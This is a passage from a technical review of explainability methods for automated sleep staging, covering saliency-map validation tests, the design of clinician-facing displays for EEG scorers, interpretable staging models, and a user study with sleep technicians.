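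Whatever replaces the deleted signal can affect the result. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023), in *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, point out that zeros are very unusual in this kind of recording, so a network may react to the flat line rather than to the loss of information. Using recordings from 22 people with insomnia, they removed the whole EEG, EOG or EMG signal from a sleep-staging network's input. They replaced it with either zeros or simulated mains hum, which real electrodes often pick up and a network should have learned to ignore. The three signals ranked in much the same order of importance with both replacements, but several effects were significantly larger with the hum.

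The filling could matter more when it replaces only a short stretch of one channel. Writing zeros over two seconds of large delta waves leaves an abrupt step at each end, and a network might respond to these steps as if they were sharp waves. Ma and Wang fill gaps in time with random noise of the same mean and variance, which avoids the flat line but lacks the rhythm of real EEG. A ranking that holds with two different fillings is more trustworthy than one tested with a single filling.

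Deleting pieces cumulatively also helps when evidence is redundant. Removing one piece at a time would wrongly suggest that neither of the two K-complexes described earlier matters, because the output falls only when both are removed.

### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model rather than the signal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map at each step. A map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the model learned. A second test trained a new model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Those labels had no real relation to the images, so this model's maps should differ from those of a model trained on the true labels.

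Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any model or training data. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. Software that displays absolute values would hide that change, so the map would still look reasonable to a viewer even though much of the model had been randomised.

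Later work found that these verdicts don't always hold. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly supports them. In its tests, methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, produced different maps when the weights were randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising weights from the output layer down.

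Tests of plain gradients on EEG gave the opposite result. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, tested twelve methods on simulated recordings in which they had planted the only feature that separated the classes. A network that beat chance must have used that feature, so the researchers knew what a faithful map should mark. Plain gradient maps stayed similar after the researchers randomised the weights or the labels, so the maps were not specific to the model or the class. DeepLIFT maps changed as they should and were the most accurate at locating features in time and frequency. Grad-CAM also responded to randomisation but was among the worst at locating a feature in time, a serious weakness when the evidence is a half-second spindle. The study did not include integrated gradients, and real sleep EEG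 is far messier than a planted signal.

Given such reversals, a team has to run the randomisation tests on its own network and recordings. Passing rules out only the worst case, in which the map doesn't depend on the model's weights at all. A method that placed marks at random, using the weights as the random seed, would also pass.

### Comparing methods with one another

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between methods as a sign that a map is right. Ma and Wang compared six methods on networks that classify EEG for depression and other abnormalities. For one network and one class of abnormal recordings, every method except Grad-CAM picked the same five channels. They also compared each method's ranking of channels with the damage from deleting each channel, and Grad-CAM did worst across the networks. They suggest that Grad-CAM does not suit transformers, which lack the spatial layout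 of the image networks it was designed for.

Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them average gradients between a baseline and the signal and so can share the same error. Ma and Wang averaged over many recordings, all correctly classified with a probability of at least 0.7, and an average ranking of channels does not show that the map of a single uncertain epoch is accurate.

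Ellis and colleagues also compared their deletion tests with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. The methods mostly agreed on which signal mattered when the predicted label was correct, but agreed less when it was wrong. In one type of confusion between N1 and Wake, for example, relevance propagation gave the EOG more weight than the EEG, but deletion did not. The explanations therefore give scorers less support in working out why a prediction was wrong, which is when they need it most.

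### Overlap with waves marked by experts

Sleep-CAM, a sleep staging model presented in *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* (Horie, Ota and colleagues, 2022), produces its map by class activation mapping, so the map is part of the prediction rather than a reconstruction made afterwards. This is an advantage for faithfulness, but the map has only one value per stage and moment for all nine EEG, EOG and EMG signals together, so it cannot show which signal mattered.

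To check whether the marked moments made sense, an expert labelled seven kinds of event, to the nearest half-second, in recordings from three healthy people in their twenties: alpha rhythm, arousals, rapid eye movements, slow eye movements, spindles, K-complexes and delta waves. For each correctly staged epoch, the researchers sorted the half-second intervals by map value and counted how often each event occurred among the high-valued and low-valued intervals. They needed both counts because delta waves fill so much of a typical N3 epoch that even randomly placed marks would often land on one.

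Intervals with high values for Wake often contained alpha rhythm, those for N1 slow eye movements, those for N2 spindles, those for N3 delta waves, and those for REM rapid eye movements. K-complexes were not frequent in the N2 intervals, although the manual treats them and spindles as equally good evidence for N2. Horie and colleagues think the network confuses K-complexes with delta waves, which contain the same frequencies, because it has no good way to measure how long a wave lasts. The map also had high values in places where the expert had marked nothing. Horie and colleagues suspect that in REM epochs without eye movements, the network relies on low muscle tone.

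A team may learn more about the model from these mismatches than from the matches. If the map is faithful, an unmarked K-complex in an N2 epoch shows a gap in what the model learned. The team could test this by deleting the K-complex. If the N2 score stays the same, the model did not use it. Overlap alone cannot show whether the model used the K-complex, because it measures plausibility, which is how well the map matches what clinicians expect to see.

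Sleep-CAM's accuracy was 86.9%, with a kappa of 0.81, on 109 recordings from mostly healthy people. Horie and colleagues compare this accuracy with the 82.0% agreement rate between experts reported in an earlier study. The comparison favors the model because it was trained and tested on labels from the same scorers.

Because of how this kind of map is built, the model cannot follow some of the manual's rules. It scores a stage by averaging the map's values over time, which discards the order of events, so it cannot give extra weight to evidence in the first half of an epoch or work out which of two stages lasted longer. It also reads each epoch alone, so it cannot continue N2 through a stretch without spindles or detect that the alpha rhythm of the previous epoch has disappeared, which is often how N1 begins. Its kappa for N1 was 0.49. Horie and colleagues expect it to do poorly on patients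 with sleep apnea, whose sleep has many arousals and isolated epochs. A scorer might have to reject an N2 label even when the map correctly marks a spindle, because the spindle comes at the very end of the epoch.

### Correlation with frequency bands

Sandhu and colleagues assigned each sleep stage one frequency band, such as 8 to 13 cycles per second for Wake, 12 to 15 for N2 and 0.5 to 4 for N3, to avoid marking waves by hand. They filtered the EEG to that band and measured its amplitude at each of the 3,000 points in the epoch. They then compared this amplitude curve with the saliency map using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the points have the same order from lowest to highest in both and 0 if the two are unrelated.

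They divided the 100 patients by the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the number of times per hour that breathing stops or becomes shallow, and trained a separate network for each group. The table gives each method's correlation, averaged over the five stages.

| Method | Healthy adults | AHI under 5 | AHI 5–14 | AHI 15–29 | AHI 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
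| SHAP | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Plain gradients | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients had the highest average correlation in every group. Sandhu and colleagues rank SHAP second in every group, but DeepLIFT is slightly ahead of it in their own figures for the healthy adults. All the correlations are low. Among the healthy adults, the highest for a single stage was 0.29, for integrated gradients on N3, which corresponds to about 8% shared variation in rank.

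They also describe a systematic link between apnea severity and map quality. For integrated gradients on N3, the correlation fell from 0.31 in patients with an AHI under 5 to 0.22 in the most severe group, but it was lowest, at 0.20, in the mild group. The networks also differed between groups, with accuracies from 67% to 76%, so a change in the correlation could come from either the network or the patients' EEG.

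Sandhu and colleagues' measure, attribution fidelity, compares the map with the signal without using the model, so it is not a sound test of faithfulness. A plot of delta-wave amplitude would score a perfect 1 on N3 without any model. The measure also favours integrated gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT. These methods multiply gradients by the signal, so their maps grow with amplitude, as does the curve they are compared with. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add trivial comparison maps and randomisation tests.

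The measure is also an incomplete test of plausibility. The band for N2 covers spindles but not K-complexes, so a faithful map of a model that relied on K-complexes would score badly. REM depends on eye movements and muscle tone as well as EEG. Sandhu and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's low scores partly reflect its coarse time scale, although tests on simulated EEG, where the right answer was known, found the same weakness. The ranking of the other four methods needs to be checked with a test that involves the model.

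### Maps from stroke patients

A map that makes sense on healthy sleepers may fail on patients, because the model may work differently on their data. Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generalisation Gap in Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, trained a network on 329 typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study. Its accuracy was 55.1% on 100 people who had had an ischemic stroke, most of whom also had moderate or severe sleep apnea. The same design reached 87.8% when trained and tested on the healthy group, and 74.7% when trained and tested on the stroke patients.

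The researchers then drew Grad-CAM maps for every epoch from four randomly chosen patients and showed them to medical experts. The experts found that the maps often marked slowing across the whole EEG, short bursts of delta waves, or artifacts from movement and electrodes, and missed spindles, K-complexes and changes in alpha rhythm. The problem was worst in REM sleep and at transitions between N1 and N2.

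Two epochs from the study show that a map's plausibility can be a poor guide to whether the label is correct. In one, the label was correct though the map highlighted mostly irrelevant parts of the signal. In the other, the label was wrong though the map highlighted areas close to the K-complexes and spindles that the experts had marked. A scorer who trusted plausible maps would have doubted the correct label and accepted the wrong one. The second map shows roughly which parts of the signal the model used, but not how it classified them. The model may have treated a K-complex as a delta wave, a confusion Horie and colleagues suspect in Sleep-CAM, or the eight other epochs in its input may have outweighed the spindles.

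The drop in accuracy is well supported, but the interpretation of the maps is less certain. Bose and colleagues do not report how many epochs had misplaced marks or how closely the experts agreed. They also did not test whether the maps showed what the model used. Since Grad-CAM locates features poorly in time, some of the marks that looked irrelevant may have been on parts of the signal the model did not use.

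### Tests to run before clinicians see a map

A team should begin with the randomisation tests, because they need few resources and a map that fails them can be ruled out. It should test the picture that scorers will see, after smoothing, thresholding and any removal of plus or minus signs, since each step can hide a change in the underlying values. Next, it should run deletion tests, with random deletion as the control and at least two ways of filling the deleted signal. If the model uses neighbouring epochs, the team should delete those as well to learn how much the label depends on signal outside the map. It should compare a map with waves marked by experts only if the map passes these tests. The recordings should come from the kind of patients the clinic treats.

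Most of the evidence so far comes from easy cases. Guo and Sun, Horie and colleagues, and Ma and Wang all tested their maps on correct predictions. A team should report results separately for at least three groups of epochs: those on which scorers agree and the model is right, those on which scorers agree and the model is wrong, and those on which scorers disagree. To form these groups, it needs recordings that several scorers have labeled independently. The model's probabilities can't replace these labels, because a model can be confident about an epoch on which experts disagree.

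When the team runs deletion tests on ambiguous epochs, it should record the gap between the proposed stage's score and its closest rival's. Take epoch A from the earlier example, which scores 2.5 for N1 and 2.4 for Wake. Its closing stretch contributes 0.5 to N1 and 2.0 to Wake. If deletion removes exactly those contributions, the N1 score falls to 2.0, and from that score alone the stretch would look like mild support for N1. But the Wake score falls to 0.4, so the probability of N1 rises from 0.52 to 0.83. The team should also expect many labels in this group to flip whatever it deletes, because at 0.52 a tiny change is enough, and it should compare the flips with those from random deletion on the same epochs.

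Plausibility also needs a different standard when experts disagree, because a single expert's marks will favour that expert's label. The team can instead ask the scorers who chose N1 to mark their evidence for N1 and those who chose Wake to mark theirs for Wake, then compare each set of marks with the map for that stage. If the maps match the marks no better than chance on these epochs, the software should not show maps for them, even if the maps pass everywhere else.

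## Designing the display around the scorer's own criteria

A map can pass all of these tests and still be useless if the scorer cannot read it in the few seconds available for each epoch. For *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore interviewed technicians about why they wanted explanations, watched one of them score to learn what evidence mattered, and then designed the screen with that technician.

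Studies of this kind are rare. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered AI in Sleep Health Management*, searched eight databases for studies of how people use or judge AI in sleep medicine and found 34. Only six were about deep-learning models for diagnosis. These focused on technical explanation methods and had not reached clinical use.

### What the technicians asked for

Hwang and colleagues interviewed ten licensed technicians from three hospitals, four with less than five years of experience and six with more. Two had never used an automatic staging program. The other eight preferred to ignore the programs' output. When the software filled in the stages, they deleted them and scored the night themselves.

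Inaccuracy was one reason, and five of the ten also named the lack of explanations as the main barrier, because checking a label without an explanation takes as much work as staging the epoch from scratch. Eight wanted explanations tied to the clinical criteria they had learned. One technician wanted to check whether a program had used appropriate features, such as spindles or the amplitude of alpha waves.

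The interviews may have overstated this demand. One sample question was in which context technicians would want explanations, which presupposes that they want them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a less leading method, used while developing a system that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers first showed clinicians predictions without explanations and waited to see what they would ask. The clinicians wanted evidence to compare with their own judgement, although the developers had expected questions about how the model worked. The system came to flag high-risk snippets of video for them to rewatch. The technicians' request is more credible because clinicians in another specialty wanted much the same thing without being asked a leading question.

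### Presence, proportion and change

For a month, Hwang and colleagues held weekly one-hour sessions in which technician A, one of the ten, scored epochs while thinking aloud and then reviewed the reasons for each label. The researchers sorted the evidence into three kinds.

The technician searches the whole epoch to see whether it contains a spindle or K-complex. Delta waves are judged by the proportion of the epoch they take up, and technician A counted them by hand. For alpha waves, the technician looks at how they change at the border between Wake and N1.

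A display that suits one kind of evidence may not suit another. A box around a single spindle shows the scorer what they need to see, but for delta waves the scorer needs to know how much of the epoch the waves fill, which a box around one wave doesn't show.

Not every scorer shares Technician A's habits. A display designed for counting is better suited to scorers who measure each delta wave than to those who judge the epoch by its overall look. A count can also mislead, because six one-second waves fill the six seconds required for N3 but six half-second waves fill only three. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one technician is a limitation, though they argue that the scoring manual supports most of that technician's feedback.

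### How the network supplies the four displays

Hwang and colleagues then met technician A for two hours a week over two months to design the displays. They chose a network whose filters already resembled the waves that scorers look for. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2020) had developed this network in *TRIER* to stage sleep from one EEG channel.

In ordinary training, each update to a filter $\mathbf{w}$ in the first layer adds up contributions from every stretch of the signal:

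$$\mathbf{w}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}^{\text{old}} - \alpha \sum_i \frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i}\,\mathbf{x}_{[i:i+L-1]}$$

Here $E$ is the prediction error, $o_i$ is the filter's response at position $i$, $L$ is the filter's length and $\alpha$ is the size of the training step. The sum mixes many frequencies, so the filter tends to look like noise. Lee and colleagues kept only the strongest response in each epoch, which reduces the sum to a single stretch of signal. They also measured the response by cosine similarity:

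$$o_i = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{[i:i+L-1]}}{|\mathbf{w}|\,|\mathbf{x}_{[i:i+L-1]}|}$$

Dividing by the two lengths makes the response depend on a wave's shape, not its size. Lee and colleagues then initialized the first layer of a normal staging network with the filters. This raised one network's macro-F1 from 0.733 to 0.749 on the 100 recordings of the ISRUC database, which Hwang and colleagues later used.

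Hwang and colleagues built three of their displays from the filters' responses, which they call activations, and the fourth from input gradients.

| Display | What the scorer can judge from it | How the software produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection boxes | Whether a pattern such as a spindle is present | Outlines stretches where the filter for that pattern responds strongly |
| Delta-wave blocks | How much delta activity the epoch contains | Converts the delta filters' response to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it |
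| Alpha activation surface | Whether alpha activity is fading | Draws the alpha filters' response as an area that grows and shrinks |
| Saliency highlights | Where the model's output was most sensitive to the signal | Colours stretches with large absolute gradients |

The delta-wave blocks depend on a threshold that may differ from the manual's 75 microvolts. Lee and colleagues rescaled the ISRUC recordings so that the middle half of each recording's voltages spanned one unit. If the tool kept this step, waves with the same amplitude in microvolts could produce a block in one person's recording but not in another's.

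Technician A liked the alpha surface because the activations exaggerated changes in amplitude and made them easier to see as an area. But the rule for N1 also requires the flatter EEG to fill more than half the epoch, and because the surface has no threshold, the scorer has to judge that by eye.

The saliency highlights are the only display derived from the model's final output. They use absolute gradients, so they cannot separate evidence for a stage from evidence against it. Lee and colleagues' illustrations highlighted the ten highest values. Any rule that highlights a fixed number of top values will mark something in every epoch, even if all the values are small.

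### Editing the filters by hand

Technician A recognised useful shapes in the filters but objected to the noise and slow drift mixed in with them. Hwang and colleagues therefore removed high frequencies from the delta filters and set everything outside the spindle to zero in the spindle filters. In the K-complex filters, they kept only the relevant part and then removed its high frequencies. The finished set covered seven patterns: alpha, theta, delta and sawtooth waves, vertex sharp waves, spindles and K-complexes.

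The edited filters look more like the pictures in a scoring manual, but the trained network had used the unedited ones. Convolution is linear, so a filter's response to a stretch of signal is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{kept}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{removed}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose a burst of muscle noise gives a delta filter a response of 1.0, with 0.2 from the slow wave in the filter and 0.8 from the high-frequency noise. After editing, the response is 0.2. If the display threshold is 0.5, the software draws no block, even though the network's filter responded strongly and may have pushed the prediction towards N3. The scorer would see an N3 label without delta blocks and couldn't find the cause.

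Hwang and colleagues do not say in the article whether they put the edited filters back into the network that made the predictions. If they did not, the boxes and blocks come from a separate pattern detector. Putting the filters back would make the display match the network's first layer, but it would also change the network, so its accuracy would need to be measured again.

Later layers of the model may ignore a spindle that the first layer detected, so a box around the spindle does not show whether the model used it, which one technician had asked to check. The box still helps the scorer find the spindle faster, and the scorer can then confirm it in the EEG. Deleting the boxed stretches and rerunning the model would show whether the prediction depends on them.

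### A few seconds for each epoch

The first prototype plotted the raw activations as curves, and Technician A couldn't use them at all. The curves contained the information that Hwang and colleagues later used to make the boxes and blocks, but reading them was an extra task that wasn't part of the scoring procedure. The technician would have had to learn what counts as a high activation and then translate it into a spindle or a proportion of delta waves. The final displays do that translation in advance, but they also hide responses that fall just short of a threshold.

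Another early version had a selection box that let the user choose a pattern and see where it occurred. Technician A objected that scoring an epoch usually takes five to ten seconds, and an easy one as little as one second, so other technicians would probably skip the selection and score on their own. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) reports a similar pace of up to two hours for an eight-hour recording, or at most 7.5 seconds for each of its 960 epochs. A selection that took two seconds per epoch would add 32 minutes to scoring that recording.

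Interaction may be more practical when a clinician considers one patient at length. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interactive system with nephrology and obstetrics clinicians in individual sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, including a tutorial. Sessions at that pace don't show whether sleep scorers would use similar controls hundreds of times a night. Optional controls could still be useful for the few epochs that a scorer has already decided to examine closely.

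### What the predicted stage leaves off the screen

Without the selection box, Hwang and colleagues had to choose what to show by default. Technician A found several sets of evidence on one screen hard to read, so the tool shows only the displays assigned to the predicted stage. It shows detection boxes, an alpha surface and saliency highlights for an epoch predicted as N2, and delta-wave blocks and saliency highlights for one predicted as N3.

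This works well when the stage is obvious. But suppose an epoch has one spindle and 6.5 seconds of delta waves, which makes it N3 under the manual, and the network narrowly predicts N2. The scorer sees a box around the spindle, which doesn't rule out N3 because spindles also occur in that stage. The scorer needs to know whether delta waves fill at least six seconds, but the software has removed the delta blocks designed to show this.

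The tool makes a false N3 easier to catch than a missed one. If the network predicts N3 for an epoch with only 5.5 seconds of delta waves, the blocks appear, and the scorer can see that there may be too few. The display would also look quite different for two almost identical epochs on either side of the model's decision boundary. This difference is unhelpful because scorers already disagree so much about where N3 begins.

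This rule is less of a problem at the border between Wake and N1, because a fading alpha rhythm is relevant to both stages and one surface can support either label.

Hwang and colleagues argue that limiting the screen to relevant evidence lets the displays explain the prediction. But the software selects evidence according to the predicted stage, and a prediction of N2 also depends on what made N3 score lower. A better rule would add the display for the second-ranked stage when the top two probabilities are close, and keep the simpler screen for clear epochs. The epoch in the example would then show both the spindle box and the delta blocks. The reasoning is the same as for a contrastive map, which compares a stage with a specified alternative.

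*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) includes accounts from designers in other areas of medicine. One recalled clinicians who wanted to know what evidence supported an AI decision and what contradicted it. Another admitted to having concentrated too much on displaying all the information. Adding the rival stage to the display only in close cases would meet the need for evidence on both sides without filling every screen.

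REM presents a different difficulty because the tool's network takes a single EEG channel as input, without the EOG or chin EMG. The scorer can see the EOG on the screen, but the explanations cover only the EEG. Marking an eye movement as a reason for the prediction would match the scorer's criteria but misrepresent the model. To show that evidence accurately, a team would have to add the EOG to the model's inputs.

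### Building the criteria into the model

Some researchers have built clinical criteria into the prediction instead of adding them to the display afterwards. *SLEEPER* (Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) started with 240 yes-or-no rules, such as whether an epoch has more than three seconds of slow waves in both central EEG channels. The researchers separately trained a convolutional network on nine EEG, EOG and EMG signals and took its embedding of each epoch, an internal representation made up of 2,496 numbers.

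For each rule, they added together the normalised embeddings of all the training epochs that satisfied it. The result is a prototype, roughly the typical embedding of such an epoch. SLEEPER then measures how similar a new epoch $i$, with embedding $\mathbf{h}_i$, is to the prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$ of rule $j$:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}_j}{|\mathbf{h}_i|\,|\mathbf{p}_j|}$$

A decision tree assigns the stage from these similarities in at most nine steps. In the example tree, the first step tests whether the similarity to the prototype for three seconds of slow waves is at least 0.56. Of the training epochs that pass, 78% are N3, compared with 6% of those that fail. A further step, based on twelve seconds of slow waves at the front of the head, leads to a group that is 96% N3.

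A scorer can follow every branch of such a tree, but the wording of a branch can mislead. An epoch may resemble the prototype for slow waves without containing three seconds of them, because the embeddings also reflect whatever else those training epochs had in common. On the ISRUC recordings, a decision tree that used the rules themselves was 67.1% accurate and one that used the similarities was 78.5% accurate, so the similarities must contain information that the rules do not.

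Al-Hussaini and colleagues kept the 96 rules that best separated the stages, which removed every rule about spindles and chin muscle tone. The tree therefore cannot use the main landmark of N2 or one of the requirements for REM. The researchers suggest that spindles hidden in other stages made the spindle rules less useful. The thresholds may also have contributed. Even the lowest required more than three seconds of spindles in an epoch, and a single spindle usually lasts 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so many ordinary N2 epochs would have failed the rule.

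Al-Hussaini and Mitchell (2022), in *Performance and utility trade-off in interpretable sleep staging*, took a more direct route with NormIntSleep. They trained a network that describes each epoch with 512 numbers, $\mathbf{E}$, and fitted a linear transformation $\mathbf{T}$ that estimates measured clinical features, such as the amount of slow-wave activity, from those numbers:

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{T}$$

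A simple classifier then predicts the stage from the normalised estimates. On the ISRUC data, the list of clinical features had 78 entries after selection, and a longer list designed without regard to the scoring manual had 249. The best results, averaged over accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa on two databases, were 0.793 with the clinical list and 0.799 with the longer one, so choosing features that a clinician would recognise lowered the score by only 0.006. The original network scored 0.821.

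The table compares each interpretable model with the network it was built on. The NormIntSleep figures are for the clinical list with logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Accuracy of the original network | Kappa | Kappa of the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEPER decision tree, ISRUC | 78.5% | 82.4% | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| SLEEPER decision tree, Massachusetts General Hospital | 78.3% | 81.6% | 0.694 | 0.742 |
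| NormIntSleep, ISRUC | 79.7% | 83.1% | 0.735 | 0.783 |
| NormIntSleep, PhysioNet | 85.5% | 86.4% | 0.800 | 0.813 |

The loss in accuracy is about one to four percentage points. *SERF* (2022) presents a successor to SLEEPER and reports that the new model comes within 2% of the best opaque networks. In Al-Hussaini and Mitchell's comparison, one version of SERF trailed their own network by 1.2 points on ISRUC but by 4.1 on PhysioNet, so the loss depends on the recordings.

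Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on ambiguous epochs. SLEEPER's decision tree found only 26.9% of the N1 epochs in the ISRUC test recordings, while agreement between the two human experts on N1 was 55.4%. A scorer would most want an explanation for these epochs, but Al-Hussaini and Mitchell do not examine their model's explanations for N1 in detail because human annotators agree on only about half of them.

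NormIntSleep's feature values need the same caution as SLEEPER's similarities. A high value for slow waves is the network's estimate of slow-wave activity, and the EEG may contain less. The software can also measure the feature in the EEG itself, so it could show the scorer both numbers. A large gap between them would be a reason to doubt the prediction, and neither a box nor a saliency map provides that warning.

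Neither model marks where in the epoch its evidence is. A scorer told that slow waves led to N3 still has to find and count them, which is the work the delta-wave blocks were designed to save. A tool could combine the two approaches by taking its reasons from the model's clinical features and marking the corresponding waves with boxes or blocks.

Clinicians share more than written criteria, so a display could also explain a prediction by showing similar cases. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) presents a model that detects epileptic discharges and explains each classification with similar EEG samples, five at a time in the paper's illustrations. The researchers asked five physicians to rank candidate samples by their resemblance to each of 100 inputs, to study whether the similarity made sense to clinicians. In sleep staging, such a display could show a borderline epoch beside similar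 epochs that scorers had labelled N1 or Wake. Comparing six traces takes longer than glancing at a box, so this display would suit epochs on which a scorer has already stopped.

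## Checking an epoch: accept, change or look again

Hwang and colleagues tested the finished tool on the nine technicians who had not helped design it. Seven of them said it helped them review the model's predictions. The technicians also agreed with one another more closely on some epochs, but they caught no more of the model's mistakes than when they saw its predictions without explanations.

### How the test worked

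The recordings came from the ISRUC database, whose 100 patients all showed signs of a sleep disorder. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 80 patients, used ten more to choose the best version, and took the test material from the remaining ten. Some of the test material was in 15-minute segments of 30 consecutive epochs, and each segment had at least one change of sleep stage. They presented the other epochs without their neighbours to see whether the explanations helped with the signal itself.

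Each technician scored every epoch twice, with a break in between so they would be less likely to remember the first reading. For one part of the material, they worked once with the model's predictions alone and once with predictions and explanations. For another part, they worked once with the full tool and once without any AI. Hwang and colleagues shuffled the order of the segments and of the conditions. They also deliberately included wrong predictions, because they expected the explanations for these to look wrong too, making the mistakes easier to notice.

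The study was not blinded. The technicians could see when they had explanations and may have guessed that the study was about them.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with the model

When technicians agreed with the model and the marks were on the waves they considered important, they confidently accepted the label and moved on.

When a technician and the model disagreed, the technician looked at the EEG again because of the marks. One technician described finding some convincing factors in the model's prediction, then checking whether their own reasoning was strong enough to overrule it. Without the explanations, they said, they might have simply concluded that the model was inaccurate. Even a technician who did not find the tool helpful came to think the model was somewhat reasonable.

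Both habits favour the model's label. If the technician and the model make the same mistake, the technician sees matching marks and stops checking early. If only the model is wrong, the marks give the technician a reason to doubt a correct reading. Looking again can also correct the technician's own mistake, so whether it helps depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree.

Both technicians who found the tool unhelpful were senior. One was strict about delta waves and thought the software marked too many of them. The other scored quickly and preferred to look only at the recording.

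The interviews cover four uses of the marks in enough detail to work through as checks. In each, the scorer has to check the raw signal to confirm something the mark does not show.

### Alpha waves at the border of Wake and N1

Five of the nine technicians consulted the alpha surface when they were unsure whether the alpha rhythm had weakened significantly. A drop in the surface shows that alpha-like activity weakened, but the scoring rule also depends on how long each pattern lasts. *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features* (Younes and Hanly, 2016) lists difficulty judging whether a waking pattern lasts more than 15 seconds among the main causes of disagreement between scorers.

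The scorer therefore has to find where the alpha rhythm starts and stops in the raw EEG and add up the time. Electrode position also matters, because alpha is strongest at the back of the head. The network that Lee and colleagues trained on ISRUC used one central channel, C4-A1. If the tool used the same channel, its surface could shrink while clear alpha continued at the back.

The scorer should also look at the eye channels, because alpha can disappear when an awake person opens their eyes. *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* lists eye blinks and high muscle tone as signs of wakefulness, and slow eye movements as a sign of N1. If the model proposes N1 because alpha faded, but the person is blinking through most of the epoch, the scorer should change the label to Wake. The scorer should reject a proposed Wake label if alpha stops after ten seconds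 and a flatter, mixed-frequency EEG fills the remaining twenty.

Some epochs remain uncertain after this check. Suppose alpha fills the first 11 seconds and then returns in three one-second bursts, for a total of 14 seconds. That favours N1, but a scorer who also counts the short gaps between the bursts could get more than 15 seconds and choose Wake. *Polysomnography in Transition* describes a meta-analysis that attributes the poor agreement on N1 to sparse alpha of this kind. The surface has no threshold, so the scorer cannot use it to decide between the two stages. The scorer should look again at the neighbouring epochs and at how this person's alpha looked when they were clearly awake. If the person never shows much alpha, a low surface is weak evidence of sleep.

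### Sawtooth waves at the border of N1 and REM

N1 and REM can look alike in the EEG, since both have low-amplitude, mixed-frequency waves. When the model predicted REM, the tool put boxes around stretches that resembled sawtooth waves. One technician said they usually disregarded these waves because the EOG has clearer landmarks for REM. Seeing the boxes convinced this technician that some epochs they might otherwise have scored incorrectly were REM. Several others said the tool helped them tell the two stages apart.

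A box shows only that a stretch of EEG resembled the filter's pattern. The scorer first has to confirm that the waves have the notched, triangular shape of sawtooth waves, then check the eye movements and chin muscle tone. Slow, rolling eye movements with normal muscle tone would justify changing the label to N1 despite the box. If the eyes are still and the muscle tone is low, the scorer needs to look at the surrounding epochs.

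The technicians may not have been able to make this check in full. Hwang and colleagues describe a screen with EEG and EOG but don't mention chin EMG. They also say the technicians had difficulty with REM because it is nearly impossible to score from EEG alone, which suggests that the eye signals were of little use in the test. The explanations covered only the EEG.

Hwang and colleagues treat the sawtooth example as a case where the model's explanation improved a technician's performance. The interview shows that the boxes drew attention to real evidence that technicians often ignore and changed at least one technician's mind. But the paper doesn't report accuracy for REM or say whether the epochs in question were REM in the reference labels, so we can't tell how often the change was correct.

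The tool shows only the displays for the stage the model predicts, so if the model labels a REM epoch as N1, a scorer cannot rely on the tool to box the sawtooth waves.

### Counting delta waves for N3

For epochs predicted as N3, the technicians said they only needed to count the delta-wave blocks instead of checking each wave in the EEG. This saved work, but it meant skipping the part of the check that could have exposed a mistake.

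The scorer needs to measure the waves as well as count the blocks. Suppose the software draws eight blocks that cover 7.2 seconds, more than the six seconds required for N3, but two of the waves, lasting 1.6 seconds together, are smaller than 75 microvolts. Only 5.6 seconds remain, so the scorer should reject N3. A spindle or K-complex nearby would support N2. If a wave is close to 75 microvolts, or hard to separate from its neighbour, the epoch remains uncertain.

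The strict senior technician's complaint about excess marks is understandable given how differently scorers treat these waves. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* reports twelve manual scorings of one night from a 76-year-old man with sleep apnea. Three scorings had no N3, and one had 67 minutes. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the sensitivity of the pattern detection. This would make the display more comfortable for each scorer, but strict and lenient scorers could then each set the software to confirm their own habits.

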